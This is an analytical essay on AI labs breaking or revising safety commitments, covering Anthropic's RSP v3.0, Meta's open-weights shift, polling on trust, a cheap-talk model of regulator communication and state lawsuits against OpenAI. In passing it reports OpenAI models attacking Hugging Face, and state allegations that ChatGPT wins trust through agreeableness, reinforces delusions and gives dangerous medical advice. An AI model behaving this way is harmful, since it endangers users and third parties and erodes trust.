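The next threshold in the old policy, AI R&D-5, resembled the one that Anthropic said in November had been met. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has written that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at AI R&D-5. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, possibly of years, or something equally disruptive. So Anthropic announced the change about eight and a half months before the old policy might have forced it to pause. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic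 has since redefined the threshold and based its November decision on models it does not yet have.

An early announcement is better for everyone than one on the eve of a release, but it doesn't show that the company disregarded the burden of keeping its commitment. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching these thresholds within two years. Anthropic said openly in its announcement that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

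### What is known about the internal discussion

Anthropic's internal deliberations are mostly not public. Outsiders know about them only from employees who chose to write about them after the change, and those reports have the weaknesses of any account that insiders give of themselves.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose posts thezvi reproduces, said that in January 2025 staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0. Drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months before version 3.0 was released. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which repeated the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. So for about a year, the public text contained a commitment that at least one influential person at the company was trying to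 remove.

Whether this was drift depends on when the people with the power to decide changed their minds. Karnofsky was an adviser. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes and the board approves them. According to thezvi, the board approved version 3.0 only "very recently" before its release. If the executives had agreed with Karnofsky by the spring of 2025, the policy misrepresented their intentions for most of a year, but if they made up their minds in the winter, it hardly misrepresented them at all. The dated drafts, the board papers and the executives' comments on both would settle this. Karnofsky also mentions a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause, which would be worth asking for.

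The published reasons are broadly consistent, although people emphasise different ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Karnofsky wrote that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. In his view, the old policy distorted the company's assessment of risk because admitting that a model was dangerous would have had drastic consequences. He also said that the poor prospects for strong regulation were not a recent discovery. If Anthropic's leaders had known this for some time, they had one of their three reasons for dropping the promise well before they told the public.

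### Which reasons were new

The political reason is the one most likely to reflect something Anthropic learned after 2023. Karnofsky points out that the first RSP appeared shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI, when strict regulation seemed more likely than at almost any time since.

Anthropic says it was surprised by how ambiguous its tests were. This is plausible, but the surprise was not recent. Anthropic had already written in its October 2024 changelog that the science of testing was too immature to say how far a model was from a threshold.

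Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. The promise to pause therefore depended on an expectation about governments, but the exception in the 2023 text covered only an extreme emergency. A reader could reasonably have understood the promise to mean that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards proved impossible.

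### Whether it was a promise

Karnofsky defends Anthropic in *responsible scaling policy v3* by arguing that it could always revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The second version of the policy supports him well, but the first supports him less because its exception was narrow. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

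Karnofsky also says that such policies were supposed to work mainly by giving companies a reason to improve their safeguards and by preparing the ground for regulation. A voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. His writing from 2023 fits this description, and even one of his sharpest critics finds him consistent. But he did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so his intentions are weak evidence of the company's.

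We can also check the claim about regulation against Anthropic's lobbying. In March 2026 Williams and Freund thought this lobbying lagged behind what the company's own argument implied. Since then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has proposed principles for AI legislation. They include a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a lab trains a new frontier model, according to *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news outlet РБК. We would expect such a proposal from a company that wants everyone bound by the same rule. It shows what Anthropic's chief executive supported in November 2026, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company intended three years earlier.

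Critics rely on what employees said. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. He also points to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once rebuked a critic for claiming that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. After version 3.0, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the RSP set out the conditions for a pause, not that Anthropic would never change them. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which suggests that he took them seriously.

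Habryka doubts that senior employees were themselves misled, since they helped draft the policy and benefited from its reputation. This is an inference about their motives that no public document confirms. Thomas gives a more ordinary explanation, that the early versions never made clear what a "commitment" was and had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". But he concedes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. This concession is among the best evidence in the dispute because it goes against his own interests.

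| Claim | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could always revise the policy | The text of the policy | The first version mentioned competitors only in an extreme emergency |
| The policy was meant to work through regulation | Karnofsky's earlier writing and Anthropic's 2026 account | He joined later, and Anthropic wrote its account after the change |
| Employees said it was binding | Habryka's memory of conversations, and Thomas's concession | Nobody has published a record of the conversations |
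| People planned careers around it | Critics' general statements, and Thomas's view that the RSP played some part in recruitment | Few people have described a particular decision |
| Anthropic let a false impression stand | The analysis by Williams and Freund, and Karnofsky's admission | It does not show that anyone intended to mislead |

The claim about careers is the easiest to gather better evidence on. Karnofsky said he had seen many general complaints but few details of who had promised what to whom. An investigator could collect job offers, recruiting messages and interview notes from 2023 to 2025, and ask the people who joined what they had been told.

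Setting aside the dispute about the past, Williams and Freund ask what Anthropic should have done in 2026. They see three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind and, as Anthropic sees it, losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause later, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They prefer the third option, though their first reaction was negative, and they think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. They also note that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed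 a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, by Anthropic's own assessment.

Their argument is persuasive about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026. Habryka agrees that the company was right to abandon a policy it could not follow, but says it should still be accountable for having made the promise. Both positions fit the evidence. Anthropic announced the main change openly and early, but it gave people inadequate warning that the promise could change. Without the internal record, outsiders cannot tell how long its leaders had known they would not keep it.

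### Meta and open release

Meta changed its policy on openness more gradually. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that letting anyone download Meta's models would be good for developers, safety and Meta. The company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and it lost little by giving its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

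In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without downloadable weights. People could use it through Meta's app and website, and selected partners could connect their software to it. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

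Meta gave fairly good notice of its change in policy. In an April 2024 interview, before the first letter, Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so became irresponsible. The 2025 letter also warned of the change months before Muse Spark came out. But since Zuckerberg had already raised the safety concern in 2024, an investigator should ask what had made it more pressing.

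The 2024 letter suggests another explanation, a commercial one. One of its main arguments was that Meta did not sell access to its models, and that argument weakens once the company starts selling it. The safety rationale looks like a pretext if internal plans from early 2025 discuss revenue from paid access and barely mention misuse, but sincere if they contain test results that alarmed people. Few such records are public, and the sequence of public statements fits both explanations.

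### Weighing the evidence

Most cases leave an investigator with some evidence on each side. Bayes' rule shows how to combine it. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds of concealment = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the lab concealed its reasons / probability of the evidence if it was honest)

Larkfield is an invented lab, and the numbers in this example are assumed. Larkfield has dropped a rule that would have made it pause, and an investigator starts with a 30% probability that it concealed its real reasons. The investigator then learns that executives had discussed dropping the rule for a year before telling anyone, and judges this twice as likely if Larkfield was concealing its reasons. The investigator also learns that Larkfield announced the change well before the rule would have applied,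 and puts the probability of such an early announcement at 30% for a lab that conceals its reasons and 80% for an honest one.

| Evidence | Odds of concealment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 | 30% |
| A year of internal discussion | 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 | 46% |
| An early announcement | 0.86 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.32 | 24% |

Together the two discoveries barely change the investigator's estimate, although each looked important on its own. The starting estimate matters more. With the same evidence, someone who began at 10% would end at 8%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 43%. Nobody knows how often AI labs conceal their reasons for changing a policy, so it is worth trying several starting estimates and reporting all the results.

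The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which they rarely are. A lab that has discussed a change for a year has had plenty of time to prepare an early announcement, even if it is hiding its reasons. If that raises the probability of an early announcement under concealment from 0.3 to 0.6, the final probability of concealment is 39% instead of 24%.

Witnesses cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose five former employees each say that Larkfield's leaders never meant to keep the rule, and each statement is twice as likely if there was concealment as if there wasn't. Treating the statements as independent would raise the probability of concealment from 30% to 93%. But if all five employees are repeating what one colleague told them after a meeting, their statements are little more evidence than one, and the probability should be about 46%. The investigator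 should ask each witness how they know before combining their statements.

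## Estimating the effect on trust

Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI companies may still use ChatGPT every day. A safety researcher who reads a lab's claim that its new model is safe has a different decision to make, which is how far to believe it. People call all of this trust, and one broken promise can affect each part differently, so an investigator should measure them separately:

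- *Stated trust* is what people say in surveys.
- *Behaviour* is what users, employees and business partners do, such as subscribing, accepting a job or signing a contract.
- *Credibility* is how much experts change their minds when the lab tells them something.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure credibility. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that Larkfield's new model is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1, and Larkfield then announces that it is safe. If she believes Larkfield would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, her odds rise to 4 × (95/10) = 38, or 97%. If she had already learned that Larkfield once hid its reasons for dropping a rule, and now thought it would call an unsafe model safe half the time, her odds would rise only to 4 × (95/50) = 7.6, or 88%. The announcement would then raise her estimate by 8 percentage points instead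 of 17. An investigator could measure this effect directly by asking experts for their estimates before and after a lab's announcement.

### Experiments on hypocrisy

People who condemn a wrong and then commit it seem to annoy others more than people who commit it without having condemned it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) proposes that listeners take condemnation as a signal that the speaker doesn't do what they condemn, and feel cheated when they find out otherwise.

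The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five online experiments. In the first, 619 participants read stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they knew nothing about the character's own behaviour. In the second, condemning the misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

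In the third experiment, 451 participants rated characters who broke a rule after condemning the behaviour, denying it, or saying nothing. Higher ratings are better. A later replication had 338 participants.

| What the character had said | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned the behaviour | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Denied doing it | 36.2 | 36.1 |
| Nothing | 44.8 | 46.7 |

In both the original study and the replication, participants judged people who had given a false impression much more harshly than people who had kept quiet. The difference between hypocrites and liars was smaller, and it shrank from 4.1 points in the original to 1.5 in the replication. A 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the replication had too few participants to settle whether people judge hypocrisy more harshly than lying.

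If this carries over to companies, a lab that promises to test its models and then doesn't will lose more goodwill than one that never promised anything. This could discourage labs from making promises.

The last two experiments tested confession. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated failing of equal seriousness didn't help. So a confession seems to work only when it corrects the particular false impression. Anthropic's 2024 admission that it had finished a round of tests three days late does that, while a chief executive's remark that "we have made mistakes" does not. An admission made after a journalist has printed the emails probably also helps less, because people have already relied on the false impression.

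Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied companies whose statements about social responsibility conflicted with their conduct. Consumers saw these companies as hypocritical whichever came first, but more so when the statement did. AI labs mostly promise first, which is the worse order. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs later found, in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, that people can see a company as hypocritical because it deceives them or merely because it behaves inconsistently. A lab whose policy drifted without intent to deceive can therefore still look hypocritical.

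Some caution is needed because a well-known related finding did not replicate. A 2007 study found that people forgive misconduct more readily in members of their own group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, by Robertson and colleagues (2024), tested this in two experiments with 610 and 606 Americans. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as a failure in its entry *Moral Hypocrisy*.

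There also seems to be no published experiment on how breaking a promise affects trust in an AI lab. A regulator could run one cheaply. It could randomly assign people to read that a lab had never promised to pause, had dropped such a promise openly, or had dropped one in secret, and then ask whether they believed the lab's next safety claim. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points.

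### What the polls ask

Most Americans have little confidence in how companies handle AI, but surveys differ on whether that confidence is falling, depending on what they ask. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, shows no change since 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show small declines. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), which uses data from the polling company Morning Consult, shows the steepest fall. It measures net trust, the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

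| Source | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Businesses not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 73% (April 2025) | 76% (March 2026) |
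| Laughlin | Do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026; 1,048 adults) |
| Laughlin | Average net trust in ten AI brands "to do the right thing" | 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |

Two of these questions ask about "businesses", a category that includes a bank with a chatbot as well as OpenAI. The averages also obscure large changes within groups. In the Pew survey, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in AI companies fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. In the Gallup survey, trust among adults under 30 dropped from 30% to 20% in one year.

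Wording can even change whether net trust is positive or negative. The ten brands in Morning Consult's April 2026 survey had positive net trust. In May, when Morning Consult asked whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the net figure was −14. Many people probably think of Gemini or Copilot as a handy product and of "AI companies" as an industry in the news. An investigator who treated the two figures as a trend would wrongly report a collapse in trust.

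The public is even more sceptical of self-regulation. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. The data come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which made its 1,690 respondents choose between the two. Admiration for the government doesn't explain the result, since two-thirds of the Pew sample had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI, and Morning Consult found that fewer people trusted the government than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Respondents may simply object to a company judging the safety of its own models. That would fit with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

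British attitudes are similar, though YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

### Whether a poll can trace a loss to one promise

None of these surveys can show whether a particular broken promise changed trust. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is a good test case, because the date is known and the promise was well known among specialists. Pew finished its interviews on 23 February 2026, the day before the announcement, but it asked about American companies in general, so its results are a poor baseline for a second survey.

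Morning Consult tracks trust in individual labs. Between April 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the announcement, net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points and net trust in OpenAI fell by 2.2. Both changes could be noise. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand, and even with 5,000 the margin of error on such a change is about 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI. The figures are therefore weak evidence that abandoning a promise gained Anthropic 3.6 points on OpenAI. In addition, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic.

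Most respondents in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those who had a view sometimes cited an event. A 62-year-old woman from Ohio, quoted in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, felt more positive about Anthropic after hearing that it had refused demands from the White House. If many people reacted as she did, that dispute could have hidden any damage to trust from the broken promise.

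Politics also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher, according to The Washington Times (2026). Laughlin links the general fall in trust since October 2025 to news of layoffs, mental-health incidents and deepfakes, none of it about a lab breaking its word. He bases this link only on the fall and the news happening at about the same time.

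Researchers could improve a survey by interviewing the same people before and after a change and asking whether they had heard about it. Even then, the people who follow AI policy closely enough to have heard would differ from those who hadn't, so the randomised experiment would be more convincing.

### Why distrust and use can grow together

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. In the same 2026 survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in AI companies. Since 49 and 59 add up to 108, at least 8% of adults must be chatbot users with little or no confidence in these companies. That share could be as high as 49%, which would be every chatbot user.

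A person can rationally belong to both, believing that a lab will break its safety promises and that its chatbot is good at explaining a tax form. In Laughlin's survey, 31% agreed that AI companies make information easier to access, but only 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. People also trusted themselves to use AI responsibly, by a net 16 points. Anyone who gives up a chatbot in protest loses all its benefits and makes almost no difference to the lab. Some people don't have much choice, since 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work and their employer may have picked the tool.

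Geography also explains part of the contrast. OpenAI's user figures are global, while most of the negative polls are American. ChatGPT's net trust was 18 in the United States, 72.5 in India and 80.4 in Nigeria. Among the countries for which Laughlin gives a trend, net trust fell over the year to April 2026 only in the United States, Canada and Australia. OpenAI made the same promises everywhere, so this pattern counts against broken promises as the main cause of falling trust, unless newspapers elsewhere covered the broken promises less.

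A growing user count is therefore poor evidence that people believe what a lab says, because it more likely means that they like the product or haven't found a better one.

### The charge that labs exaggerate danger

Some rivals accuse labs of a gap in the opposite direction, in which executives warn the public about dangers they privately consider small. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Warnings can also serve as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. If Jordan and her colleagues are right about condemnation, a lab may gain more by condemning recklessness in the industry than by describing its own precautions.

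The charge matters more now that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Polls don't measure how many people believe it. A third of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, but the survey included no statement about companies exaggerating them.

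Internal documents could help test whether executives are exaggerating the danger. If they are, their private estimates of it should be lower than their public ones, and the company should spend little on protecting itself. They might also give investors a calmer account than legislators, or support only rules whose costs fall mainly on smaller competitors. If they are sincere, their concern should also show up where they gain nothing from it, such as in security budgets or messages between colleagues, and it should sometimes lead them to delay a release.

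The private record that has come out so far does little to support the charge as a general account of the industry. In a private 2016 email, Sutskever warned his co-founders about unsafe AI. OpenAI employees pressed executives to monitor new models more closely, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic told prospective investors, whom it cannot legally mislead, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

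Still, the OpenAI executives who answered those employees put the release schedule first. If they thought the existing monitoring was inadequate, they were taking the danger less seriously in private than the company did in public. An investigator should also test each warning separately, since a lab can exaggerate the risk of a distant catastrophe while playing down a fault in the product it is selling.

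### Who relied on the promise

A practical way to estimate the damage from a broken promise is to identify the people who relied on it, then ask what they would have done without it and whether they can leave. For example, a researcher who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the 20% pledge may have lost a lot. For most purposes, a national poll is a poor measure of this damage, because few people ever heard of the pledge.

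| Audience | What it might have done without the promise | Whether it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly the same, since few choose a chatbot for its maker's safety policy | Easily, if a rival's product is as good |
| Researchers | Taken a better-paid job | Yes, but they can't recover the years they spent, and may forfeit shares |
| Donors | Given to another charity | They can stop giving, but rarely get their money back |
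| Business partners | Asked for the promise in the contract, or chosen another supplier | Often only when the contract ends |

Suppose the eight researchers who joined Larkfield each gave up $150,000 a year for the two years before the papers stopped. If an investigator finds that five of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere, those five lost 5 × 2 × $150,000 = $1.5 million in total. If the evidence shows only that the number was between three and seven, the estimate is $0.9 million to $2.1 million.

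These researchers did get two years of open publishing, so some would say they lost less than that. Others may have lost more, for instance if they had built a career on being able to show their work. Interviews alone can't establish how many relied on the promise, because people who feel betrayed tend to remember always having cared about it. Messages they sent to friends in the week they accepted are better evidence.

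People's ability to leave affects the lab's incentives as well as the size of the loss. If three researchers can resign and take a project with them, Larkfield has a reason to consult them before changing the rule. A donor whose money it has already spent has much less influence. People who never used a Larkfield product but live with the risks of its models have nothing to withdraw.

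## Estimating the effect on regulators, and what they can do

Regulators are meant to protect everyone exposed to a lab's risks, including people who never use its products. They get much of their information about a new model from the lab that built it, and the lab cares what they conclude. Regulators can still learn from the lab's statements, but how much depends on how far its interests differ from their own.

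### What an interested speaker can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out this limit in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener acts on it. The message is cheap talk, which means that it is free to send and the listener can't check it.

Suppose the safety of Larkfield's new model is a number *s* between 0 and 1. Larkfield knows *s*, but the regulator starts out thinking every value equally likely. She forms an estimate, *e*, and decides how strictly to treat the model. She loses (*e* − *s*)², so she wants her estimate to be right. Larkfield loses (*e* − *s* − *b*)², so it wants her estimate to be too high by *b*. If *b* is 0.05, they want nearly the same estimate.

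Even this small conflict rules out exact reports. If the regulator believed any number she heard, a lab at 0.40 would report 0.45. She would learn to subtract 0.05, the lab would then add 0.10, and so on. Only a few broad claims can remain credible, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", each covering a range of the scale. When the regulator hears a claim, her best estimate is the middle of its range.

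A lab exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two claims. If the border is at c, the range below has width w₁ and the range above has width w₂, the two estimates are c − w₁/2 and c + w₂/2. The lab wants an estimate of c + b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

c + b = c + (w₂ − w₁)/4, so w₂ = w₁ + 4b

Each range has to be 4b, or 0.2, wider than the one below it. If w is the width of the narrowest range, three ranges fit, because w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1 gives w = 0.133. Four ranges don't fit, because 4w + 1.2 = 1 would make w negative.

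| Claim | True safety | Regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The strongest safety claim, "good", is the least precise, because labs at 0.48 and 0.99 both make it. Labs that say "poor" fall within a narrow range, so a regulator learns more from an unflattering admission than from an assurance.

In general, N claims can survive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The next table shows what happens as the lab's bias grows. The error is the square root of the regulator's average squared error.

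| Bias, b | Most claims that can survive | Range of the strongest claim | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from the lab's statements and does just as well by ignoring them. She may also ignore them when b is smaller, since the model gives only an upper limit on how much she can learn from them.

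These results assume that Larkfield knows exactly how safe its model is, that the regulator knows b, that they deal with each other only once, and that nobody can check or punish a false claim. Labs are often unsure about their own models, as Anthropic was about its biology tests, which makes their claims less informative than the table suggests. Penalties, repeated dealings and rivals who can contradict a lab make claims more informative.

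The choice of the bias b matters most. A bias of 0.05 describes a lab that wants the regulator to be almost right. A lab that wants to look as safe as possible, however dangerous its model is, would make the strongest safety claim every time, so a sensible regulator would learn nothing from it. Internal documents are useful even if they contain no lies, because they show how far the lab's aims differ from the regulator's.

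### What a false assurance costs

A promise damages regulation if a regulator holds back a rule because of it. Suppose a testing rule would cost Larkfield $10 million a year. The rule would prevent $40 million a year in expected harm if Larkfield would not otherwise test its models, and no harm if it would. The rule is therefore worth making if the probability that Larkfield will test voluntarily is below 75%.

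The regulator initially puts the chance that Larkfield will test without a rule at 60%, so the rule has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × 40 − 10 = $6 million a year. Larkfield then promises to test. She raises her estimate to 80%, the expected net benefit falls to 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −$2 million a year, and she shelves the rule. If Larkfield never meant to test and she needs two years to find out, the promise has cost the public 2 × (40 − 10) = $60 million.

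A lab's promise made no difference to regulation if the proposed rule would have failed anyway, for example because the legislature didn't have the votes. An investigator therefore needs the regulator's private records as well as the lab's, and can check draft rules, minutes and officials' emails from the weeks around the promise to see whether anyone cited it as a reason to wait.

### Public support and private lobbying

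Lobbying can reveal a lab's real interests, because a company asking for an amendment has to say what it wants. In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month, *Time* magazine published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They showed that in September 2022 OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems automatically as high-risk under the planned AI Act. High-risk systems would face strict duties on testing and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models lighter duties.

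OpenAI told *Time* that it had commented at policymakers' request, that the draft law had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The dates help its case, because OpenAI wrote the paper before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. A person can also consistently want licences for very powerful future models and oppose strict rules for GPT-3. But licensing future models burdens a lab much less than strict duties on a product it already sells, and the public mostly heard about the licences. The documents don't establish that OpenAI's lobbying changed the law, since Google and Microsoft had also argued for lighter duties on the makers of systems like GPT-3.

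Google is a more recent case. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI needed to be regulated. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the US Senate to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. The measure would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Google had publicly opposed state regulation that March, when it asked the White House for national rules on frontier AI to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The remaining gap is that Google publicly asked for national rules instead of state ones, but reportedly supported a ban on state rules before any national ones existed.

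Regulators already hold much of this evidence. They can also ask a lab to state in writing what it has told other governments about similar rules, and compare its answer with the letters those governments received.

### When a statement creates liability

Public statements are more credible when a false one can cost the speaker money. American consumer law creates this risk without mentioning AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and most states have a similar law. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, sets out the tests. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material (it matters to people's choices) and is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

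The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive, so it can win without any evidence of private reasoning. Internal records still help, because they show which test results the lab had when it told customers that its agents ran in a secure environment. Fraud is harder to prove, because the accuser usually has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

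Unfairness is a separate claim that doesn't depend on what the company said. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. As Brinsa points out, speculative harm is not enough, so general worry about advanced AI would not support a case.

Deceptive-practice law fits some broken promises badly. It protects consumers, so it doesn't cover a legislator who shelved a bill because of a lab's promise. Vague claims are also hard to punish, because courts tend to treat them as boasts that nobody relies on. A lab could argue that its safety framework is not material, since hardly any customer has read it. That argument is weaker when a supplier has described AI agents as "isolated" or "monitored" in a sales presentation to a business customer.

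### Florida's suit and the eight that followed

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses five OpenAI entities and Altman personally of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

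The claims about teenagers are the most specific. Florida alleges that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, although the free version did not verify anyone's age and the parental controls introduced in September 2025 worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. A court can check each of these points, but it will find less to check in OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which Florida also cites. Florida also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm don't mention that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a warning about mistakes to its users, but someone who has only seen the advertisement won't have read it.

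Florida pleads OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", which means it expects to find proof later. The most serious charge in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* is that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. To prove it, Florida would still have to obtain the warnings and the replies through discovery.

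The state does quote some private documents. It cites Greg Brockman's 2017 notes as evidence that executives were planning to make a profit, but it quotes the line about commitment to the non-profit and omits the more careful statement that follows. It also quotes the remark that "making the money for us sounds great and all", which is harder to read innocently. But Brockman wrote the notes five years before ChatGPT existed, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI misled its users.

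OpenAI has not yet faced trial on these allegations. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI developing new models until it had more safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The order would also require guardrails from a third party and stop OpenAI offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on the request has been reported.

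Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gains users' trust by being agreeable, then reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These cases are also at an early stage.

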